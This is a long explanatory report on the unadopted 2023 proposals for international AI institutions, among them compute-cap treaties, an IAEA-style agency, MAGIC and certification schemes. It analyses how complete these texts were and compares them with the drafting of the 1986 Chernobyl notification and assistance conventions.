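# The unadopted 2023 proposals for international AI institutions and their use in a later crisis

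## What was proposed in 2023, and what was left unadopted?

In 2023, researchers, campaigners, company leaders and United Nations officials used papers, open letters and public statements to ask governments to put the most powerful AI systems under some form of international control. Some wanted an agency with inspectors, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Others wanted a treaty, a worldwide limit on the computing power used for any one AI model, a single shared laboratory, or a standing panel of scientists. The proposals concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in several cases superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in almost every intellectual task. Governments adopted none of these schemes in the form proposed.

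Interest has since returned. When world leaders met in New York in September 2026, AI was high on the agenda and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). If a proposal exists before a crisis, governments can take it up quickly afterwards. Whether they could use the 2023 proposals this way depends partly on how governments adopt new policies, and political scientists have a standard account of that process.

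### Kingdon's model of a policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out this account of policy change in his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), he described three streams that run separately and can come in any order, rather than a sequence in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out the options and the politician picks the best one. Major change becomes possible only when the streams meet during a policy window, a short period in which a problem has political attention and a prepared solution can be adopted.

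The first stream consists of problems. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), an issue enters this stream through public feedback on existing programmes or through major events that draw attention to something the public thinks policymakers can solve. A sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the agenda is called a focusing event. Kingdon thought that even a large focusing event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry that people already had at the back of their minds.

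The second stream is solutions, which develop slowly. Specialists circulate an idea, and others object to it and rework it, a process Kingdon called "softening". The ideas that survive are technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost, are acceptable to the public and have a reasonable chance of winning support from elected politicians. The third stream is politics, which includes elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the national mood.

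The most important point for a prepared draft is that the streams move at different speeds. Attention can shift to a new problem within days, while a workable solution may take years. Advocates who want to use a window therefore write their solution beforehand and wait for a problem that suits it, though most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only if policymakers know a solution already exists.

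Kingdon developed his model by studying the US federal government. Scholars have since applied it to at least 65 countries, the European Union and the UN, but not always carefully. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, repeats an earlier reviewer's complaint that the model's users share terms but define them differently. It also notes that Kingdon built the model to explain how issues reach the agenda, and that it was only later extended to actual decisions. Both cautions apply to international AI policy, where the model is more useful as a checklist than for making predictions. There is no world legislature, so "policymakers" means dozens of governments with different interests, and a topic can fill summit agendas for a year without any of them deciding anything.

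### Why 2023 looked like a window

The 2023 window, the period of high political attention to AI that ended with the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, began when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Murray (2023), ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January. On 22 March 2023, campaigners at the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter now has 31,810 signatures.

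On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, but no leader from Meta did. The statement proposed no policy, but it made the problem harder to dismiss because people building the systems were now also giving the warning.

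Eight days earlier, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that governments might merge the leading efforts into one project, or that developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. They did not want to halt the development of superintelligence, and argued that doing so would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

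UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the agency idea on 12 June, at a press briefing mostly about disinformation. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said he would be favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he valued for its expertise and its regulatory functions, though these were limited. He said only member states could create such a body. He also doubted that fixed rules would suit a field moving so fast, since norms set today would probably be outdated tomorrow. He promised an expert advisory body, which he launched later that year, according to the United Nations' press conference page. In July the United Kingdom used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting on AI, as UN News reported in *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than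 pushing us apart* (2023).

Researchers were meanwhile filling the stream of solutions. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies, each with a precedent:

- a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, like the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization;
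- a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to the technology, like the vaccine partnership Gavi;
- an AI Safety Project to pool researchers and computing power, like the particle physics laboratory CERN.

Several of the eleven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper presented the four bodies as idealised models and listed open questions about each, including how to persuade states to join. Nabil writes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also favoured something like CERN. Nabil opposed a single global agency and wanted the UN to start AI initiatives within its existing bodies.

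Campaigners went further in October. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a moratorium on developing advanced AI everywhere except one secure international facility. They did not address whether states would agree to it. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) combined that consortium with a global limit on training and compulsory safety evaluations. On 31 October, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, called for mandatory registration of advanced models, outside audits and procedures for immediate shutdown (*IDAIS-Oxford Statement*, 2023, as summarised by ETO AGORA).

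The next day the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration (UK government, 2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration* (UK government, 2023), they accepted that frontier AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. They undertook to address it through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that appears four times. The declaration created no agency and set no limit on training.

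All three of Kingdon's streams were present: a problem that leading scientists and company heads vouched for, a supply of solutions, and a host government and a Secretary-General who wanted action. The fit was imperfect, because no disaster had occurred to act as a focusing event, and policymakers had had months rather than years to get used to the solutions. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), the treaty text that set out the limit on training, appeared only in November, the month of the summit.

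### The list of proposals

A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), cites two more texts from 2023. In one, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying jurisdictions. The other, by a different group, is a blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which Miotti drew on. The main proposals, including these two, are listed below.

| Date in 2023 | Author | Proposal | Type |
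|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute | Six-month pause in training beyond GPT-4, with a government moratorium as fallback | Temporary cap |
| 22 May | OpenAI | Authority to inspect and audit projects above a threshold | Agency |
| 12 June | Guterres | Body inspired by the IAEA | Agency |
| Undated | Sunak | Research body like CERN | Joint research centre |
| July | Ho and colleagues | Four complementary institutions | Scientific panel, agency, access partnership, joint research centre |
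| August | Trager and colleagues | Certification of jurisdictions | Certification scheme |
| Undated | TAISC drafters | Treaty blueprint | Treaty |
| October | Hausenloy and colleagues | MAGIC, with a moratorium elsewhere | Joint research centre, cap |
| October | Miotti and Wasil | MAGIC, a global limit on training, compulsory safety evaluations | Joint research centre, cap |
| 31 October | IDAIS participants | Registration, audits and shutdown procedures | Mandatory rules for developers |
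| November | Miotti | Ban on AI above a set amount of computing power | Treaty, cap |

### Training compute

The limit in the October and November texts applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a decimal point. A compute cap legally bans training any model with more than a set amount of compute. Miotti proposed banning training above 10^24 FLOP and wanted states to regulate anything above 10^21.

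One chip running continuously at an illustrative 10^15 operations a second would take 10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the ban. A thousand such chips would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, and would pass the lower threshold of 10^21 in about 17 minutes. The cap applies to total operations, so a developer gains no legal advantage by using fewer chips for longer. In practice, though, a developer who wants to pass the cap soon must bring a great many chips together.

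Hausenloy and colleagues chose to control compute mainly because chips are physical and detectable, cloud companies already track large training runs, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Insofar as better algorithms cause that fall, a developer can build the same model with fewer operations and stay under a compute threshold. Both Miotti's treaty and the MAGIC paper therefore provide for lowering the thresholds over time.

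### From draft text to binding treaty

States would normally need a treaty to make a cap binding across borders. A government or an international body usually writes the first draft, though private authors can too. Delegates from interested states then negotiate the text until they can all accept it. A state that signs the treaty shows that it supports the text and intends to seek approval at home. Most major treaties bind a state only if it also ratifies them, a formal act of consent that in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. A treaty usually enters into force, and so binds its parties, once a set number of states have ratified it.

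All states could sign Miotti's treaty. It would enter into force 60 days after the second state deposited its ratification with the UN Secretary-General, and a state that ratified later would be bound 30 days after its own deposit. A party could leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Because it needed only two ratifications, the treaty could start quickly, but it would bind only the states that had joined. A company in any other country could go on training above the limit.

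In 2023 the treaty text did not get past the draft stage, and its drafters seem to have expected this. Miotti offered it as a template for world leaders, and a co-drafter's post, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, asked for follow-up work to strengthen it and describe the compute limits in more detail. Most of the other proposals described an institution and left the legal text for others to draft.

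### What governments adopted instead

Most of what governments adopted was voluntary or national. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the main measures. The White House obtained voluntary safeguards from seven AI companies in July 2023 and issued an executive order in October that chiefly told federal agencies to prepare assessments. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August. The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers, and the European Parliament passed the EU's binding AI Act in March 2024. The UK government told Parliament that the Bletchley summit had also produced a scientific report under Bengio's leadership and the first AI Safety Institute, a British public body for testing models. According to the government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, not including China, and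 the EU joined ten companies in backing cooperation on safety testing. Some of this overlaps with the proposals, so "unadopted" here means only that governments did not adopt them in the form proposed.

The 2023 proposals and what was later adopted overlap most on the scientific panel. Guterres's advisory body published an interim report in December 2023 that assumed several institutions rather than one, and by March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single global body had faded. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, with helping to bring about two new UN bodies. They are not neutral on this point, since their organisation had urged the advisory body to propose an international panel.

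In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, much as Ho and colleagues' proposed Commission on Frontier AI would have done, and governments and others discuss it at the Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel presented a preliminary report. Both bodies are much weaker than the agency proposed in 2023, which would have carried out inspections and audits. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that they could gain "more teeth", enough to start work on norms and principles, only when their mandates come up for review in 2027 or 2028.

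## How complete were the 2023 texts?

Apart from Miotti's treaty text, the main 2023 proposals were designs without treaty wording, and they varied widely in detail. A prepared draft saves time after a crisis only if the slow work is already done, and in treaty-making that is often the wording. Diplomats can edit a clause that specifies who must do what, by when, and who decides if the parties disagree. "An agency that can inspect AI laboratories" may be sound policy, but someone still has to turn it into clauses, and states may find out only then what they disagree about.

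### The compute-cap treaty

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* contained a preamble and fourteen articles, and drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the TAISC blueprint.

Article I defines nine terms, and some need more work. "Advanced hardware", which states must later declare, means powerful chips that can produce a system above the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP. A single chip running at 10^15 operations a second could meet this definition, because it would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. The treaty counts FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train large models with 16-bit or smaller numbers, and Miotti gave no rule for converting between them. The treaty also leaves unclear which operations count, since it refers only to the compute "required to develop" a system.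 *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a disagreement among researchers over whether a threshold should cover only the initial training or also later improving and running the model.

Article II, which contains the main obligations, requires each party to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of military and civilian systems above 10^24 FLOP. Miotti made no exception for models that already existed, so a state would have to take any model above the limit out of service. This is a far larger demand now that leading developers train well beyond the limit. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

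A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the compute used to train them. An inspector could apply the numerical ban by counting operations, but the second ban requires someone to judge whether a system performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and Miotti did not say who would do this. States must also report suspected developers of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response.

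Articles III and X both provide for the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban threshold, but neither gives the meeting a voting rule or the power to change the number. Article VI assigns the job of changing it to an agency the parties have yet to create. By contrast, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the EU's AI Act gave the task of revising its threshold to the EU AI Office, and President Biden's 2023 executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. The review also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wanted revisions as often as every couple of months.

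Article IV requires each state to prepare at least one emergency response plan and show that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous development. For example, a state might stop a training run as it crosses the limit, or cut off a model's API, the online connection through which outside software uses the model. States must test these plans regularly. Article VIII adds a hotline between leaders, a reporting channel for developers and protection for whistleblowers.

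All this would help a state that had joined before an accident more than governments that turned to the text afterwards. Miotti did not define an emergency, set a deadline for the first plan, or give any state or body the power to order a halt in another country. The treaty also has no clause allowing states to apply it provisionally while their legislatures consider it.

The least detailed part is verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Under Article V, states report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". Miotti did not say how many chips make a large concentration or which authorities would receive the reports. The parties accept that checks must cover declared sites and be able to detect secret ones, but their only promise about independent investigators is to negotiate a protocol.

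Article VI is another promise to negotiate, this time over the agency itself. It would verify compliance, study powerful systems and adjust both thresholds. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The article contains no deadline, budget, governing board or voting rule. Most of the treaty sets out what each party "undertakes" to do, but this article describes the agency as a plan, listing the tasks for which it "would be responsible".

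Articles VII and IX commit the parties to work in good faith on sharing the benefits of AI and on preventing an arms race. Article XI lets states regulate more strictly than the treaty requires. Under Article XII, the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and one party cannot take another to court without the other's agreement. No article sets a penalty for a breach or restricts chip sales to countries outside the treaty.

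The final clauses are nearly finished. States can sign until the treaty enters into force and accede afterwards, and texts in six languages have equal authority. However, if neither of the first two states to ratify had a leading developer or chip maker, the treaty would take effect without stopping any training runs. Article VIII also mistakenly has two paragraphs numbered 3, and Article XI contains the typo "FLIP threshold".

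A foreign ministry could start editing the prohibitions, the emergency plans and the final clauses immediately. It would have to write the inspection protocol and the agency's statute itself, and states are most likely to disagree over these parts. A 2025 successor to the cap took up both again.

### A single laboratory

Miotti and Wasil intended the compute cap and MAGIC to work together. The cap would stop companies racing towards dangerous systems, and MAGIC would research advanced AI under international control. Developers of powerful systems would have to provide evidence that the risk of extinction stayed below an acceptable level.

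The treaty does not quite fit this plan, because Article II requires every party to prohibit systems above the limit and makes no exception for an international laboratory. The country that hosted MAGIC would therefore have to ban MAGIC's most advanced work. One sentence would fix this, but nobody had yet combined the papers into a single draft.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two compute thresholds for MAGIC. Training runs above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by national authorities. Runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal worldwide by default. The paper proposes 10^24 FLOP for the higher threshold but gives no figure for the lower one.

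Member governments would first order cloud companies to refuse training runs above the limit. To sustain the ban, they would later track AI chips in a directory and restrict exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Members would also verify each other's enforcement, though the paper does not settle how. Such controls looked manageable in 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues quoted Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute to train a leading model.

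The laboratory's researchers would start with models of about GPT-4's ability. They would try to match existing capabilities with designs they could prove safe, and would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Staff would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments on machines isolated from the internet, and risk prison for leaking. The paper's precedent is the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. The example is awkward because Soviet agents inside the project passed on details of the bomb's design.

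Countries without leading AI companies would receive a share of the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expected these to be scientific tools at first, similar to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They expected the countries to receive a share of the profits from general-purpose systems later. For security reasons, fewer countries might take part in the research than in the moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues also admitted that putting safety research in one place could slow it down, and mentioned a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

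The paper explicitly leaves out the legal rules needed to enforce the ban. It does not say who would appoint the director, how members would vote, or who would decide that a model was safe enough to release. It does propose a route to adoption, in which the United States and a few other countries would impose national moratoria that would become the basis for a treaty.

### An agency and its possible companions

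OpenAI's founders described their agency in one paragraph. They listed its powers but gave no threshold, legal form, membership or voting rule, so a negotiator could take a mandate from the text but no clauses. They suggested that companies first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then implement them. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Companies could go on developing models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits of this kind, and the founders considered the systems of 2023, including their own, to be well below it. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but wrote that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

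Ho and colleagues began by listing eight tasks that international bodies might perform, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips, and asking which goals each one served. They then grouped the tasks under four proposed bodies and assessed each body, often with some doubt.

The Commission on Frontier AI would summarise scientific knowledge for governments. An assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had involved 234 scientists and drawn on 14,000 papers, but the Commission would have comparatively little research on the risks of advanced AI to summarise. Ho and colleagues also feared that governments would politicise the work, and thought that less formal scientific panels might respond faster.

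*International Institutions for Advanced AI* described several degrees of monitoring for its proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organization could audit national regulators, or it could inspect large data centres, roughly as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. More intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on. States had struggled to negotiate verification for chemical weapons and had failed to do so for biological ones. Members could encourage other countries to join by withholding AI technology or computing resources from those that stayed out, or by refusing to import AI from countries without certification.

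The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or commission AI systems and offer them to countries that the market serves badly. But the same general-purpose systems could help malicious users, and some countries might lack the education and infrastructure to benefit from them. The AI Safety Project would depend on companies giving outsiders access to their models. Researchers can run many tests through an API, but they need a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to study its inner workings. Companies guard these weights closely. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful.

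Ho and colleagues left open whether new or existing organisations should perform these roles. Their paper would help a government decide which body to ask for, but it contains no threshold figure, amendment procedure or founding statute. A scientific commission can work without a compute threshold or inspection rights, which may help explain why the General Assembly created such a panel in 2025.

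### Certification backed by trade rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that national regulators apply international minimum standards to the developers in their territory. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual models, after checking both their laws and their ability to enforce them.

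Trade restrictions would give jurisdictions a reason to seek certification. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration can already keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country falls short of international standards.

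In a stronger version, a state would have to adopt these trade restrictions before it could be certified. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort that each state would rather leave to others. Here the punishment would follow by default, and states would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues recognised that if one important market left, others might relax their own rules and the whole agreement might collapse.

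As an example of what the standards might require, they described three licences:

- one for developing and deploying any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, with details of the data, training method and hardware submitted in advance;
- one for companies that train models above a certain amount of compute;
- one for data centres with more than, say, 1,000 data-centre-quality chips, whose operators would account for their chip purchases and report customers training frontier models.

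Under this scheme, a developer needs permission at 10^24 FLOP, the point at which Miotti had required development to stop.

Trager and colleagues compared weighted voting, permanent board seats and consensus, but did not choose between them. They suggested that a rule like the IAEA's, which reserves board places for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, might reconcile powerful states with conflicting interests. Under their proposal, a smaller country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which would cost less than building its own regulator. A country with leading laboratories would supervise them itself, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn technical secrets.

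An appendix gives Trager and colleagues' first reading of the world trade agreements. They thought such trade restrictions would be legal, because states may restrict trade to protect safety, health or essential security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A trade ministry could use this legal argument, although it is not treaty text. The IAIO might not need a treaty, since national trade laws would enforce its standards.

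That would be an advantage after a shock, but the scheme has two large gaps. It covers only civilian AI, so a government could train a military model outside it. Border controls also work better on physical goods than on software, as Trager and colleagues acknowledged.

### The five proposals compared

In the table, "drafted" means the proposal contains legal wording that a diplomat could edit, even if that wording is thin. "Sketched" means the proposal describes an idea or a set of options, and "absent" means it contains nothing usable on the point.

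| Feature | Compute-cap treaty | MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Four bodies, Ho and colleagues | Certification, Trager and colleagues | Agency, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | Drafted: civilian and military AI, nine defined terms | Sketched: all advanced AI outside one laboratory | Sketched: highly capable, general-purpose systems | Sketched: civilian frontier AI | Sketched: superintelligence projects |
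| Threshold | Drafted: ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | Sketched: ban above 10^24 FLOP | Absent | Sketched: licence above 10^24 FLOP, as an example | Sketched: capability or compute, no figure |
| Who may change it | Sketched: a future agency | Sketched: lower it over time, nobody named | Absent | Sketched: the IAIO, through regular revision | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Sketched: consensus on key documents, for the Commission only | Sketched: three options | Absent |
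| Verification | Drafted: states report hardware. Sketched: inspections | Sketched: cloud companies' records, chip directory | Sketched: from self-reporting to inspections | Sketched: audits of jurisdictions | Sketched: inspections, audits, tracking of compute and energy |
| Enforcement | Drafted: national bans, reports to the Security Council, no penalties | Sketched: export controls | Sketched: conditional access to technology and markets | Sketched: import and export bans | Sketched: limits on deployment |
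| Emergency clause | Drafted: national plans with regular tests | Sketched: the laboratory aborts training at signs of danger | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Entry into force | Drafted: 60 days after the second ratification | Sketched: national moratoria, then a treaty | Absent | Sketched: a small group may start first | Sketched: companies, then countries |
| Gains for non-frontier states | Drafted: a general promise to share benefits | Sketched: research results and profits | Sketched: affordable access to AI | Sketched: market access, monitoring as a service | Absent |

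None of the five texts drafts a voting rule. This would matter soon after any of them took effect, because better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less strict every year. If the parties could change the threshold only by unanimous agreement, any state with a growing AI industry could block a reduction.

The other proposals could fill some of the gaps. The 1,000-chip figure from the certification scheme could define a large concentration of hardware in Article V of the treaty, and the export controls in MAGIC would give the parties some leverage over countries that stayed out. The central obligations are harder to combine. Under a licensing system, companies would go on training models above 10^24 FLOP, whereas Miotti and the MAGIC paper called for them to stop. A government would have to choose between these aims before merging the texts.

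*International Agreements on AI Safety* also found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower compute thresholds than national and EU rules. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden order required developers to report training above 10^26. Miotti's ban would start at 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

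### The objection to copying existing institutions

Most of the designs drew on an existing organisation. In a United Nations University working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) objected that none of the usual models could be "copy-pasted" and that launching an international organisation for AI seemed premature.

The IAEA can verify compliance because it has clear standards to check against. AI had no such standards at the time, and only a few dozen leading experts were evaluating models. The IAEA also deals with states, while companies build most advanced AI. The agency's coordinated research projects take one to two years at best to produce results.

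CERN was a poor match because its founding countries pooled their money for research that none of them could do alone, while AI companies can already build frontier models separately and have little commercial reason to merge their work. The founding countries also never prohibited anyone else from building a particle accelerator.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) mainly regulates aircraft after manufacturers have developed them, but an AI system may become dangerous during development. ICAO also takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard. Hausenloy and Dennis thought the IPCC was the most promising model for a first step and put its annual budget at about $6 million, but governments can ignore its advice. They concluded that the UN should focus on building norms and consensus rather than on technical regulation.

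Both authors also co-wrote the MAGIC paper, which appeared the following month. In the UN University paper they accepted that an exclusive laboratory would reduce risk more than an ordinary joint research centre, but expected both to run into practical and political trouble. MAGIC does answer the point about incentives, because companies would not need a commercial reason to pool their work if governments banned advanced development everywhere else. But the proposal then depends mostly on the ban, for which the paper supplies no legal rules.

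Trager and colleagues offer the best reply, although they published before the objection was made. They combined features of ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering. In their design, national regulators would deal with companies, which addresses the complaint that international agencies deal only with states. They also pointed out that states can move fast. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, in about a month. Ho and colleagues had presented their four bodies as idealised models, and Hausenloy and Dennis also recommended combining several approaches. The objection therefore counts more against the phrase "something like an IAEA" than against the detailed designs.

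The lack of agreed standards is harder to answer. Trager and colleagues intended their scheme to operate once there was enough international consensus on minimum standards, but Hausenloy and Dennis found that this consensus was missing. A compute cap partly avoids the problem, because an inspector can count operations without judging whether a model is safe. But inspectors would need access to data centres, which Hausenloy and Dennis expected to be difficult to obtain.

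The reply on speed is also weaker than it looks. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the major powers had shared interests in aviation but have more divergent ones in AI, and that such negotiations often take much longer. The Chicago precedent also concerns the founding treaty, not the later technical standards, which are where the two-year delay arises. Trager and colleagues suggested that a private or public-private body could revise those standards more quickly, though it would have somewhat less legitimacy with governments.

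## Have drafts written before a crisis been used after one?

The clearest example followed the Chernobyl disaster. When the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the IAEA had already published two sets of guidelines on nuclear accidents. Five months later, its member states adopted two treaties that drew heavily on them. But the treaties were modest. They gave extra tasks to an agency that had existed since 1957, and negotiators left out some of the guidelines' more demanding parts.

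### The guidelines before Chernobyl

The IAEA had worked on the problem for decades. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's 1987 article in the agency's own bulletin, describes a 1959 plan for helping member states after an accident with radioactive material. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and from 1977 several European countries signed bilateral agreements on warning and assistance.

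In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, asked experts to study how countries could help each other in a nuclear emergency. The first result was the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Neighbouring countries could use it as a model for a permanent agreement, or a country in an emergency could immediately agree to its terms with whoever offered help. It covered questions such as who would command and pay for a foreign rescue team, and who would be liable if the team caused damage. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) provided a similar model for warnings between neighbours. Both documents were voluntary.

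The United States had also put forward a proposal in 1981. In August 1986 its delegate recalled that proposal and said that the international community had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the last few months. His remarks are in the minutes of the drafting talks, included in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The major accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had not been enough to produce a treaty.

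### Five months from explosion to treaty

The Soviet Union did not officially notify the IAEA until two days after the Chernobyl explosion. By then radiation had spread over much of Europe, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Much of the anger in Western Europe was about this delay. The obvious remedy was faster notification, which the agency had already worked on.

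Australia proposed agreements on notification and assistance in early May, and on 21 May the IAEA's Board called for experts to draft them. The agency's staff prepared working drafts, which it later printed in one volume with the guidelines. Experts from 62 states began work in Vienna on 21 July and approved both texts on 15 August.

The hardest argument was over nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted states to report any accident that might send radiation abroad, including one involving a weapon or a weapons test. The United States opposed any mention of weapons, and its delegate's instructions to do so remained in force until the day before the final meeting. The chairman then found a compromise in a new Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. Several nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report such accidents.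 India's delegate still thought the conventions had "congenital defects", but he did not block them.

The IAEA's General Conference adopted both texts on 26 September. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

Part of this speed came from the convention's final clauses. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the convention takes effect thirty days after three states agree to be bound. A state can agree by signing, without ratifying later, and a state that needs its legislature's approval can apply the convention provisionally in the meantime. The IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986) recorded that enough states had signed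 on these terms by 2 October to make the date of entry into force certain. Miotti's treaty needs only two states, but both must ratify it, and it has no clause for provisional application.

Argentina's delegate called the small number of states in this design a worrying sign of the interests behind the convention, and objected that a state could bind itself by signature alone. Membership later grew, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists 133 parties to the notification convention, including four international organisations.

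### What negotiators kept and what they weakened

Much of the guidelines' content reappeared in the conventions, and some of it in almost the same words. The table compares the main points.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary advice, mainly for neighbours | Binding on all parties |
| Events to report | Releases that may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety, with a practical rule based on emergency planning zones | The same general test, without the practical rule |
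| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Content of a warning | Facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, protective measures | Nearly the same list |
| Joint planning and exercises | Detailed recommendations | States "may consider" further agreements |
| Cost of assistance | The country receiving help pays, unless the two agree otherwise | The helper may offer free help; otherwise the recipient pays |
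| Legal protection for helpers | The recipient should shield them from claims | The recipient must shield them, but states can opt out |
| Disputes over assistance | Arbitration if either side asks | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out |

The most serious loss was the practical rule for when to send a warning. Under the 1985 guidelines, a nuclear plant would have an emergency plan with set categories of danger and a planning zone around the site. If the plan required the operator to alert local authorities and the zone crossed a border, the government had to warn its neighbour at once. At least for plants near a border, this left little room for argument about when to warn.

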